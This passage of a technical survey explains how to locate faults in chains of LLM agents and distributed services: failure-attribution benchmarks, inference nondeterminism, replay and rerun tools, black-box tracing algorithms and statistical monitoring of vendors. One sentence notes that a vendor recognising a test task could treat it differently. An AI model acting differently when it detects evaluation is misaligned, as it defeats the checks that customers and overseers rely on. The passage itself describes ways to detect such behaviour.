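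Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the numbers that smaller models compute internally as they read each step. With a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. They conclude that the models' internal numbers contain more information about the mistake than their answers do. But the classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, and it might have picked up patterns in the test set, such as where in a log the labelled mistakes usually fall.

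*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) replaces the language model with a small model that scores each step without writing any text. It took 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model, and Zhu also reports higher step accuracy than such methods. For a company with many failures to sort, speed may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

### How this compares with services

It is tempting to set these figures against those for services, such as the 90.0% of Train Ticket failures in which the best AI investigator named the right service. On TraceElephant, the best score for the right agent from reading the records alone was 65.9%. But the tests differ in almost every respect:

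| | Train Ticket failures | Who&When | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to find | One of 50 services | An agent and a step | A component and a step |
| Source of the right answer | The testers injected the fault | Experts read the log | Experts read the complete record |
| Failures included | Those that caused errors or delays | Wrong or missing answers | Wrong or missing answers, and failed software repairs |
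| Evidence | Metrics, logs and traces, including normal operation | Outputs of one run | Inputs, outputs and configuration of one run |

A random guess would name the right service 2% of the time in Train Ticket, but the right agent 12% to 29% in Who&When. TraceElephant's main results also come from GPT-4o, which is much older than the Claude model behind the 90.0%. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether faults are easier to find in services or in agents.

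The agent tests are closer to the travel booking in that a run enters Who&When because its final answer was wrong or missing, even if every step reported success. Language models can find some of these mistakes by reading the messages.

However, none of these test sets contains a chain of agents run by different companies. The researchers ran every agent themselves and could read at least each agent's output. Chen and colleagues designed TraceElephant for developers with full access, and consider failures often too ambiguous to guide repairs when only outputs are visible. A test for the travel customer would have to hide everything inside the vendors' agents and keep only the messages entering or leaving the customer's own system. Tools for building such a test are starting to appear. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents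 llmmas-otel, a program that can inject faults into an existing group of agents and record what happens when one agent contacts another, calls a tool or queries a language model.

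## Testing a suspected cause by running the chain again

A diagnosis made from records is still a hypothesis. To test it, an investigator can change the suspected cause, run the system again and see whether the failure goes away. This is routine with services but harder with agents, because a rerun may end differently even when nobody has changed anything.

### How operators test a service

Suppose E slowed from 50 to 250 ms shortly after its team released a new version. The quickest test is to roll back to the previous version. If E returns to 50 ms, the release was probably at fault. But traffic may have fallen at the same time, or restarting E may have cleared a queue, and either could make E faster regardless of the version.

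Operators can rule out such coincidences by running the old and new versions side by side and sending each a random share of the requests. Both versions then run under similar conditions, so a lasting difference between them almost certainly comes from the release.

Engineers can also replay recorded requests in a copy of the system, where they can try one change after another without affecting users. The copy needs the data that the original had at the time, and stand-ins for outside services so that a replayed purchase does not charge anyone's card. Even then, replaying requests may not reproduce a fault that depends on unlikely timing, such as the race condition at AWS.

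A failure can also continue for hours after the right repair, as it did at AWS, so a repair that seems not to work does not rule out the suspected cause.

### Why an agent may not repeat itself

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Customers cannot always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a customer sends.

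Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

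The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects how it divides up long sums. This can change the results slightly, which can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. The rest of the answer then continues from a different word. In the notation Y = f(X, U), other customers' requests are part of U.

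Changes in server load or batching rarely alter the answer or tool call in any single reply. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the load on a server and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change in the batch altered the model's tool call for two of 188 queries. But an agent needs many replies to finish a task. If each had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 50-reply task would have about a 40% chance of at least one change.

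The hardware matters too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the processors can also alter the answers. Outside the model, web pages change and agents may store memories of earlier tasks. Some actions also have lasting effects, so rerunning step 6 of the travel booking would buy a second trip. A faithful rerun has to deal with all of these:

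| What may differ | Example in the travel booking | What would keep it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | The fare agent words its search differently | The same random numbers |
| Rounding | A near-tie between two dates goes the other way | Reproducible serving on the same hardware |
| The model | Vendor C has installed an update | A fixed version |
| The outside world | The original fares have sold out | Recorded replies from tools |
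| Stored memory | The travel agent has a note of the complaint | A copy of the memory from before the run |
| Real effects | The rerun pays for a second trip | A test mode |

### Making the model repeatable

Engineers can remove the effect of other customers' requests by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The method is slower, though. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. *CoRun* (2026) reports that such methods can cut the number of requests a server handles by up to 74%.

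Newer methods produce deterministic output with less slowdown. Xin and colleagues keep the fast calculation routines but stop the batch from affecting which one the server uses. Each token then takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in normal operation, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the existing deterministic modes. Qi and colleagues make only selected requests deterministic, so a vendor would not have to slow down every customer's work. However, their guarantee holds only while the hardware, software versions and batch size stay the same.

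Speed is therefore becoming a weaker reason for a vendor that runs its own model to refuse, though one that rents a model depends on its supplier. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also distinguishes reproducible arithmetic from fixing the random numbers used to choose words. An exact repeat at a temperature above 0 needs both.

### How much whole runs vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. They tested three models in two agent programs, each at two temperatures. The gap between the best and worst of the ten overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

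Success on a particular task varied much more than the overall score. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another on the same expense claim.

Stronger agents may be more consistent. *AgentLens* (2026) ran 32 coding scenarios five times each with a mid-range model, chosen because its results were expected to vary. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on 16. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each, starting from a fresh copy of the desktop. It fully completed 42 tasks every time, never fully completed six and gave mixed results on two. Its steps still varied between runs. For example, it cleaned up a list of film titles correctly all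 five times, but used between two and seven batches of actions.

An investigator should therefore measure how much a particular chain varies before deciding how many reruns to make.

### Replaying the start of a run

An investigator who suspects step 3 does not want steps 1 and 2 to change as well. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a tool, SymTrace, that repeats the beginning of a run from its records:

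1. During the original run, it records every request to a model or tool, along with the reply.
2. For the replay, it restarts the agents with the same task and settings.
3. Whenever an agent makes a request, it checks that the request matches the record and returns the old reply. If they don't match, it stops.
4. At the chosen step, it switches back to live models and tools.

This works if the agents' own code always responds the same way to the same replies, and if the investigator restores or isolates anything relevant that the record doesn't cover, such as a database.

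Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failures from three agent systems, all run at temperature 0. The same failure recurred 67.97% of the time when they restarted the task from the beginning, and 80.78% of the time when they replayed the steps before the failure. Most replays repeated only two or three steps before the agents ran live again, which limited the benefit. With nine or more repeated steps, the gain was about 26 percentage points.

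The live part of a replay could still differ from the original run. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request normally in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a manual check suggested it was wrong in at least 3% of cases.

Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful tasks three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A single rerun of the travel booking could therefore end differently even if no one had corrected the fares.

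### What reruns added on TraceElephant

Chen and colleagues tested whether reruns would help GPT-4o find the failing steps in TraceElephant's 220 failures. The model first read the complete record and named up to three suspected steps. For each one, it wrote what should have happened without the mistake. The system then replayed the task to that step, edited the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and checked whether the next three steps went as expected or the old problem returned.

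| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Reading the records, then rerunning | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The reruns identified the right step in about seven more failures and the right agent in about two more. The 10% improvement the paper reports for steps is relative to the original 30.3%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain for agents to the records, which already showed each agent's role and how the agents worked together. The procedure may explain why the gain for steps was small too. Reruns could only help choose among suspects that GPT-4o had already found, so they could not help if all of these were wrong. The model could also have been wrong about what should have happened.

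Chen and colleagues also watched only three steps of each rerun, so the test could show that an agent's behaviour had improved but not that the task would have succeeded. They stopped there because many failures came from the design of the whole system, which one correction might not overcome, and because longer reruns introduced more random variation.

Rerunning the chain may also point to a different step from the one in the answer key. If someone corrected the fares at step 3 of the travel booking, steps 4, 5 and 6 would probably all go well, which would support step 3 as the cause. But under TraceElephant's definition, the cause is step 5.

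### Running the corrected task to the end

Other researchers let the rest of the task run and check the final result. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, reruns everything after it and looks for replacements that turn failure into success. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a failed run into trials, each starting with a new plan. It then edits the plan or an instruction in the suspected trial and continues from there. This turned 18% of failed trials into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another.

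Ma and colleagues treat a suspicion as confirmed if the failure disappears, and as refuted if it persists even though the agents carried out the change. They could confirm or refute 30% to 60% of their suspicions, depending on the tasks. They also found that several different changes could each repair the same failure. In the travel booking, for example, a change at either step 3 or step 5 might work, so a successful change at one step does not show that the other steps were sound.

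A successful rerun may not even show that the change removed the original problem. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the web pages they retrieved did not contain the data. In a complete rerun, the agents still lacked the data but gave the accepted answer, 30%, while acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns.

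Targeted changes worked better than trying again. In Luan and colleagues' test, restarting the task up to three times repaired 6.90% of the 536 failures. A single change at a step with visible symptoms, with instructions tailored to them, repaired 20.15%. A change at a random step repaired 3.73%, but it did not include tailored instructions, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right step.

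### How many reruns are enough

Suppose both vendors cooperate and the customer wants to test the fares. Steps 1 and 2 come from the record. In 20 reruns, step 3 returns the original July fares. In another 20, it returns fares for June, the month the customer wanted. Everything after that runs live in a test mode. The results are:

| Fares returned at step 3 | Reruns | Correct bookings | Success rate |
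|---|---|---|---|
| July, as recorded | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| June, corrected | 20 | 14 | 70% |

Some bookings succeed despite the wrong fares because a later agent notices the wrong month and asks again, while others fail for other reasons, such as a wrong airport, even when the fares are right.

The difference is 30 percentage points. With success rates p₁ and p₂ and n reruns of each kind, its standard error is

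SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n) = √((0.24 + 0.21) / 20) = 0.15

The usual 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.30 ± 0.294, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 59 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for such small samples, gives about −1 to 54 points, so the reruns do not quite rule out that the correction made no difference.

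To narrow the interval to plus or minus h, the customer needs

n = 1.96² × (0.24 + 0.21) / h²

For 10 points, h is 0.1 and n is about 173 reruns of each kind. If each booking took a minute, running all 346 one after another would take almost six hours. Real comparisons can need similar numbers. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested pairings of coding agents and models 52 times each on one task and estimated that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

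If the outcome were fully repeatable, one run of each kind would be enough, because the July run would always fail and the June run would always succeed. But the result would apply only to that exact task under those conditions, and a slightly different request might end differently.

### From a failure rate to one failure

The 40 reruns give an estimate of how much the fares affect the chance of failure. The customer may instead want to know whether the fares caused this particular wrong booking. The success rates aren't enough to determine that, even if they are exactly 40% and 70%.

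Suppose that 60 of 100 bookings would fail with the July fares and 40 would succeed, while 70 of the same 100 bookings would succeed with the June fares. At most 40 of those 70 would also have succeeded with the July fares, so the correction must save at least 30 bookings. It could save all 60 that failed. The chance that it would have saved a typical failed booking is therefore between 50% and 100%.

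The record of the actual run can help show whether the fares caused the wrong booking. If vendor B's agent copied the July dates into the itinerary and everything else was right, the fares are a convincing explanation. If the itinerary also had the wrong airport, the booking would probably have been wrong even with June fares.

### What a vendor would have to offer

To make such a test possible, a vendor would have to offer three things.

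The first is a fixed version of the agent, including its model, instructions and tools, that stays available after the vendor moves to a newer one. Specifying the model by name does not guarantee a fixed version. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this in every run, but note that the software build behind a hosted model can change at any time.

The second is saved state. The vendor needs the agent's memory as it was before the chosen step, and the recorded replies from its tools and from other companies. The vendor can keep all of this on its own servers. The customer would only have to identify the run, choose the step and supply the corrected input, so the vendor could allow a rerun without revealing its instructions or other trade secrets.

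The third is a test mode in which stand-ins replace the systems that handle payments, bookings and messages to other people. The stand-ins should reply as the real ones would, because a different reply may change what the agent does.

Vendor B would need the same arrangements from vendor C. If vendor C refused, vendor B could replay the recorded fares, or a corrected version, to its own agent. That would show how the fares affected the later steps, but not why vendor C's agent chose the wrong month or what it would have answered if asked again. A vendor could also run the whole test itself and report the results, but the customer would then have to trust its count.

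The customer can test its own checking agent without the vendors' help by giving it the recorded July itinerary 20 times and a corrected June itinerary 20 times. If the agent usually approves both, the customer has found a weakness it can fix itself, whichever vendor introduced the wrong month.

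## What can be learned about an agent that shares no records

A vendor may offer neither records nor reruns, which leaves the customer with only the messages it exchanges with that vendor. Engineers faced a similar problem before Dapper, when companies built large systems from different suppliers' programs, usually without the source code. *Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes* (Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues, 2003) presents two ways to find the slow component in such a system using only the messages that pass between components.

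### Matching calls to the calls they contain

The first method, the nesting algorithm, needs the time, sender and receiver of every message, and whether it is a call or a reply. In the services example, A calls C, and C calls D before it replies to A. C's call to D therefore starts and ends within A's call to C. The algorithm uses this pattern in four steps:

1. It pairs each call with its reply.
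2. For each call that C makes, it lists the calls to C that started earlier and ended later. Any of these could be the cause.
3. It chooses the most likely cause.
4. It joins the matched calls into paths, groups identical paths, and averages the time each service took.

The third step is the hardest, because a busy service handles several requests at once. Suppose A calls C at 0 and 4 ms, and C calls D at 10 and 14 ms before replying to either request. There are four possible delays between a call to C and a call to D:

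| Call from A to C | C calls D at 10 ms | C calls D at 14 ms |
|---|---|---|
| At 0 ms | 10 ms later | 14 ms later |
| At 4 ms | 6 ms later | 10 ms later |

The algorithm counts every possible delay, weighting each by 1/n when a call has n possible causes. A delay of 10 ms occurs twice and scores 1, while 6 and 14 ms score 0.5 each. The algorithm therefore matches the first call to D with the first request and the second call with the second request. Over thousands of requests, the true delay forms a clear peak, while the false ones spread out.

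This works only if a service finishes its own calls before it replies. If C replied to A first and called D afterwards, the call to D would not fall inside any other call.

### Correlating message times

The second method, the convolution algorithm, does not require information about which messages are replies, so it also works for systems such as email. It searches for a delay after which the timing of messages leaving a component matches the timing of messages arriving there.

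The algorithm divides time into short steps. Let x(t) be the square root of the number of messages from A to C in step t, and y(t) the same for messages from C to D. For each possible delay d, it computes

R(d) = Σ x(t) y(t + d)

where the sum covers all the time steps. Suppose A calls C at 0, 37 and 90 ms, and C calls D at 10, 47 and 100 ms. With a delay of 10 ms, all three pairs line up and R is 3. No other delay lines up more than one pair. The algorithm accepts a peak if it is far enough above the average, for example by four standard deviations. The square roots stop busy moments from dominating, because v messages in both steps add v to the sum instead of v².

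A peak needs many messages, so the algorithm misses rare paths. It is also slow, taking almost two hours to process 500 seconds of simulated traffic that the nesting algorithm processed in about two seconds on a faster computer.

### How accurate the two algorithms were

To check the algorithms, Aguilera and colleagues needed messages whose true paths they knew. They simulated a web application, recorded messages from a demonstration pet shop application, and collected the delivery records of 11,683 emails that one of the researchers had received. They then hid the identifiers that linked the messages.

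In the simulation, both algorithms found the server that had been given an extra 200 ms of delay. The nesting algorithm measured the added delay as 184 ms, and the convolution algorithm measured it as 200 ms. The nesting algorithm also coped with missing messages, and losing up to about 1% of all messages made no difference. It made more mistakes when many requests overlapped or delays varied widely.

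The convolution algorithm found every common route in the emails. Its false-positive rate was 21% to 29%, but ignoring routes with fewer than 100 messages removed all the false ones at every time step except the coarsest.

These results are encouraging for common paths, but Aguilera and colleagues did not yet have access to a heavily used commercial system, and none of the reported experiments used messages captured from a network.

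### WAP5

Some of the same researchers then studied systems spread across the internet, where machines' clocks sometimes disagreed by minutes or even hours. In *WAP5*, Reynolds, Wiener and colleagues installed a small library on each machine to record when its programs sent and received messages, so measuring the time a message spent inside a machine required only that machine's clock.

WAP5 gives each possible cause a probability. If a message arrived t milliseconds before another one left, and the usual delay is about m milliseconds, the weight of that link is

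weight = e^(−t/m)

The possibility that the outgoing message had no cause gets a weight of e^(−4). Suppose C usually waits 10 ms before calling D, and two requests arrived 5 and 20 ms before a particular call. Their weights are 0.61 and 0.14, and the weight for no cause is 0.02. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights become probabilities of 80% for the more recent request, 18% for the older one, and 2% for no cause.

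Reynolds and colleagues tried WAP5 on two content delivery networks, each with more than four million messages in an hour. The paths it found matched published descriptions of both systems. In one system, it found two similar paths on which the original website took 321 ms and 28 ms to respond. But they give no accuracy rate, and the match with published descriptions does not show how often WAP5 linked individual messages correctly.

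### TraceWeaver and DeepFlow

Two newer systems try to reconstruct the path of each request. *TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024) uses the start and end times of the calls at each service, and a call graph that shows which other services each service calls and in what order. Replaying requests one at a time in a test copy of the system can reveal the call graph.

TraceWeaver first rules out impossible matches, such as a call to E that began before D had replied. To choose among the rest, it needs an estimate of how long C usually waits before calling D. It can't measure this delay directly until it has matched the calls, so it starts by comparing averages. In the earlier example, requests reached C at an average time of 2 ms and calls to D left at an average of 12 ms, so the average delay must be 10 ms however the calls match up. TraceWeaver uses this estimate to match a whole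 group of requests together, then uses the matches to improve the estimate, and repeats.

The method from Ashok and colleagues reconstructed 93% of traces correctly on demonstration applications, compared with 70% for the best older method tested. On data from Alibaba, its accuracy was between 80% and 99%. That data contained only 0.5% of requests, so they shortened the time between requests to imitate heavier traffic.

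*Network-Centric Distributed Tracing with DeepFlow* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses more direct evidence. On every machine, DeepFlow runs a monitoring program that uses eBPF to watch other programs send and receive data. Within a service, it links messages that the same thread handled one after another. Between services, it matches messages by their TCP sequence numbers, which stay the same in transit.

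Over two years of commercial use, DeepFlow identified more than 71 serious performance problems at over 26 companies. One customer had spent a day looking for the cause of a timeout, then found the faulty component within 15 minutes of installing DeepFlow on the running system. In tests, DeepFlow reduced the number of requests a system could handle by up to 7%.

DeepFlow can link the wrong messages if a program passes a request from one thread to another, or if one thread switches between requests. Ashok and colleagues found that this approach became much less accurate as traffic grew. Their comparison put DeepFlow at a disadvantage, though, because they lacked some of the thread identifiers it relies on and had to treat all requests as if one thread had handled them.

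In *ChainScope*, Hong, Castellano and colleagues (2026) add a trace identifier to network packets inside the operating system. They report up to 2.2 times the accuracy of existing methods that leave the application's code unchanged. ChainScope still needs a monitoring program on every server.

### Why these methods don't reach the vendor's agent

All these methods require the messages on both sides of a component to determine what it does with a request. DeepFlow can trace closed software, such as game servers that other companies wrote, because its users run that software on their own machines. The travel customer does not run vendor B's agent and sees only the messages it exchanges with that agent. With those messages alone, the nesting algorithm has no inner calls to match and the convolution algorithm has no second signal.

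WAP5 has the same limitation. When it has no records from a machine, it shows the machine and its network connections as a single block with one total delay.

Placing observers can be difficult even with the owner's permission. Reynolds and colleagues also studied a computer maker's customer-support system, where they could not install their library, so they had to capture network traffic at five points. This required expensive equipment and on-site staff, and they still could not cover every route.

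Response times can hint at what happens inside a server or an agent. One server in the WAP5 study had two typical response times, and the slower one, about 18 ms, strongly suggested that the server was reading from a disk. If vendor B took 12 seconds longer whenever a request involved fares, the customer might guess that B's agent was consulting another service, but the delay alone would not identify that service.

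Even if both vendors allowed observers on their links, the timings would not reveal that the month was wrong. Aguilera and colleagues said their tools were not meant to check whether a system behaved correctly. WAP5's library does not record message contents, and DeepFlow usually reads only the headers.

### Checking each reply

The customer does see vendor B's itinerary, where the mistake appears. An ordinary program could compare the month in the itinerary with the month requested and stop the booking before step 6 if they differ. Other simple rules could check that the return flight is after the outbound one, the prices add up to the total, and the currency is right.

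Rules catch only the mistakes that someone anticipated, and they need something to compare the reply with. A fare of €300 might pass every rule even if the real fare is €500. The customer could catch this error by looking up the fare on the airline's website. A second source is most useful if it is independent of the first. Another travel agent might also get its fares from vendor C, so both could give the same wrong price.

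The customer should keep every request, reply and check result. These records provide the labels showing which bookings went wrong.

### Sending test tasks

The customer can also send requests whose correct answers it already knows. For example, it could ask for a June itinerary on a particular route and check the month, airports and number of passengers. Fares change, so the customer would need to look up the correct price just before each test. It should also vary the wording and mix the tests with ordinary requests, since a vendor that recognised a test could treat it differently.

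A customer can use test tasks to run experiments without access to the agent's internals. Suppose the customer suspects that an agent is reading "06/07" as 6 July instead of 7 June. It could send 100 requests with the date in that form and 100 otherwise identical requests with "7 June 2027" written out, in random order. If errors were common in the first group and rare in the second, the date format would almost certainly be the trigger. The customer could then write out its dates in full without knowing which vendor's agent had misread them.

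### Comparing vendors

Another option is to give the same tasks to a rival travel agent. This helps to separate a fault in one vendor's service from an unusually difficult set of requests. Suppose the customer sends 200 tasks to both:

| | Rival correct | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor B correct | 170 | 6 |
| Vendor B wrong | 18 | 6 |

Only the 24 tasks on which the results differ help show which vendor is more accurate. If the vendors were equally accurate, each would make about 12 of the errors on these tasks. Vendor B made 18, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so vendor B is probably less accurate on this kind of task. The six tasks that both vendors got wrong may have ambiguous instructions, or both vendors may rely on the same faulty supplier.

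If the customer knew which suppliers each travel agent used, such comparisons could also provide the differences in route that spectrum-based ranking needs. For instance, errors that appeared with every travel agent that used vendor C, and with no others, would suggest that vendor C was the source.

### Detecting a change in the answers

If a vendor replaces its model, a customer may want to know before errors appear. Even an unchanged model's answers vary, so the customer has to compare patterns across many answers.

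A question with a few short answers makes this easier. Suppose the customer asks vendor B's agent 100 times to name the best month to visit Rome, and does the same a month later:

| Answer | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| May | 60 | 35 |
| September | 30 | 45 |
| April | 10 | 20 |

A chi-squared test measures how far such counts are from what an unchanged pattern would produce:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

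If the pattern had stayed the same, the best estimate for each month would be 47.5, 37.5 and 15 answers. This gives χ² ≈ 12.9, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

So the answers have probably changed, though not necessarily for the worse. The cause could be a new model, new instructions, or a web page that the agent now reads. The test can also miss an update that affects only kinds of request it doesn't cover. The test is most useful as a warning to run more test tasks and consider starting a new baseline.

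### Comparing error rates

Suppose the customer sends vendor B 200 test tasks each month, with the same mix of routes and dates. Vendor B's agent gets 6 wrong in the first month and 18 wrong in the second, so its error rate rises from 3% to 9%. Over both months, the rate is 24/400, or 6%. The usual test divides the difference by the standard error it would have if the true rate had stayed the same:

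z = (0.09 − 0.03) / √(0.06 × 0.94 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.5

A difference this large, in either direction, would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time. If the tasks and the checks were equally demanding in both months, something probably changed at vendor B or at a company it relies on.

The evidence is weaker if this is the most striking of many comparisons. A customer that watched 12 vendors and investigated every z beyond ±1.96 would have at least one false alarm in about 46% of months. The customer should run another set of tasks before acting on an alarm.

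The customer can also estimate how many errors the change caused. At the old rate, the customer would have expected 6 errors in the second month, so 12 of the 18 are extra. If nothing else changed and the change prevented no errors, it caused about two-thirds of that month's errors. If it also fixed some old problems, it must have caused more than 12. The estimate is rough either way, because the true rise in the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11 percentage points.

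### From many failures to one

These figures do not show which 12 errors the change caused. For an error picked at random from the 18, there is about a two-thirds chance that the change was responsible. Sorting the errors by type can make the answer more definite:

| Type of error | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong month | 1 | 13 |
| Wrong airport | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong price | 2 | 2 |
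| Total | 6 | 18 |

All the extra errors are wrong months. Under the same assumptions, the change caused about 12 of the 13 wrong-month errors and none of the others. So a customer booked for July instead of June has much better evidence that the change caused the error than a customer booked to the wrong airport. Sorting errors by type can also reveal a change that leaves the total the same, such as six wrong prices one month and six wrong airports the next.

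The table still doesn't show whether vendor B's agent asked for the wrong month or vendor C's agent returned it. The customer could test vendor B's agent on tasks that need no fares, such as planning a route for given dates. If it often got the month wrong there too, vendor C's agent could not be the only source of the problem. If it made no such mistakes, the fault could be in vendor C's agent or in the way vendor B's agent writes its fare requests. Asking a language model to read the customer's messages would not solve this. In TraceElephant's tests, finding the source of a failure became harder without the agents' inputs, even though every agent's output was available.

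Reconstructed traces have a similar weakness. In one experiment, Ashok and colleagues added delays at two services and used TraceWeaver to examine the slowest 2% of requests. The results correctly identified both services, although some individual traces were wrong. In another experiment, they simulated a test of whether a new recommendation program satisfied users better than the old one. With traces that were 90% accurate, they could detect the improvement by sending 2% of traffic to the new program, compared with 20% without traces. But if an engineer used one of those traces to explain a particular user's complaint, there would be a one in ten chance that the trace was wrong.

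An error rate may be enough for the customer to decide to change vendors, add a check or ask for a lower price. But to claim compensation for one booking on the grounds that vendor C's agent caused the mistake, the customer would need the fare request and the reply. A contract could avoid the need to trace each mistake by linking vendor B's fee to its measured error rate.
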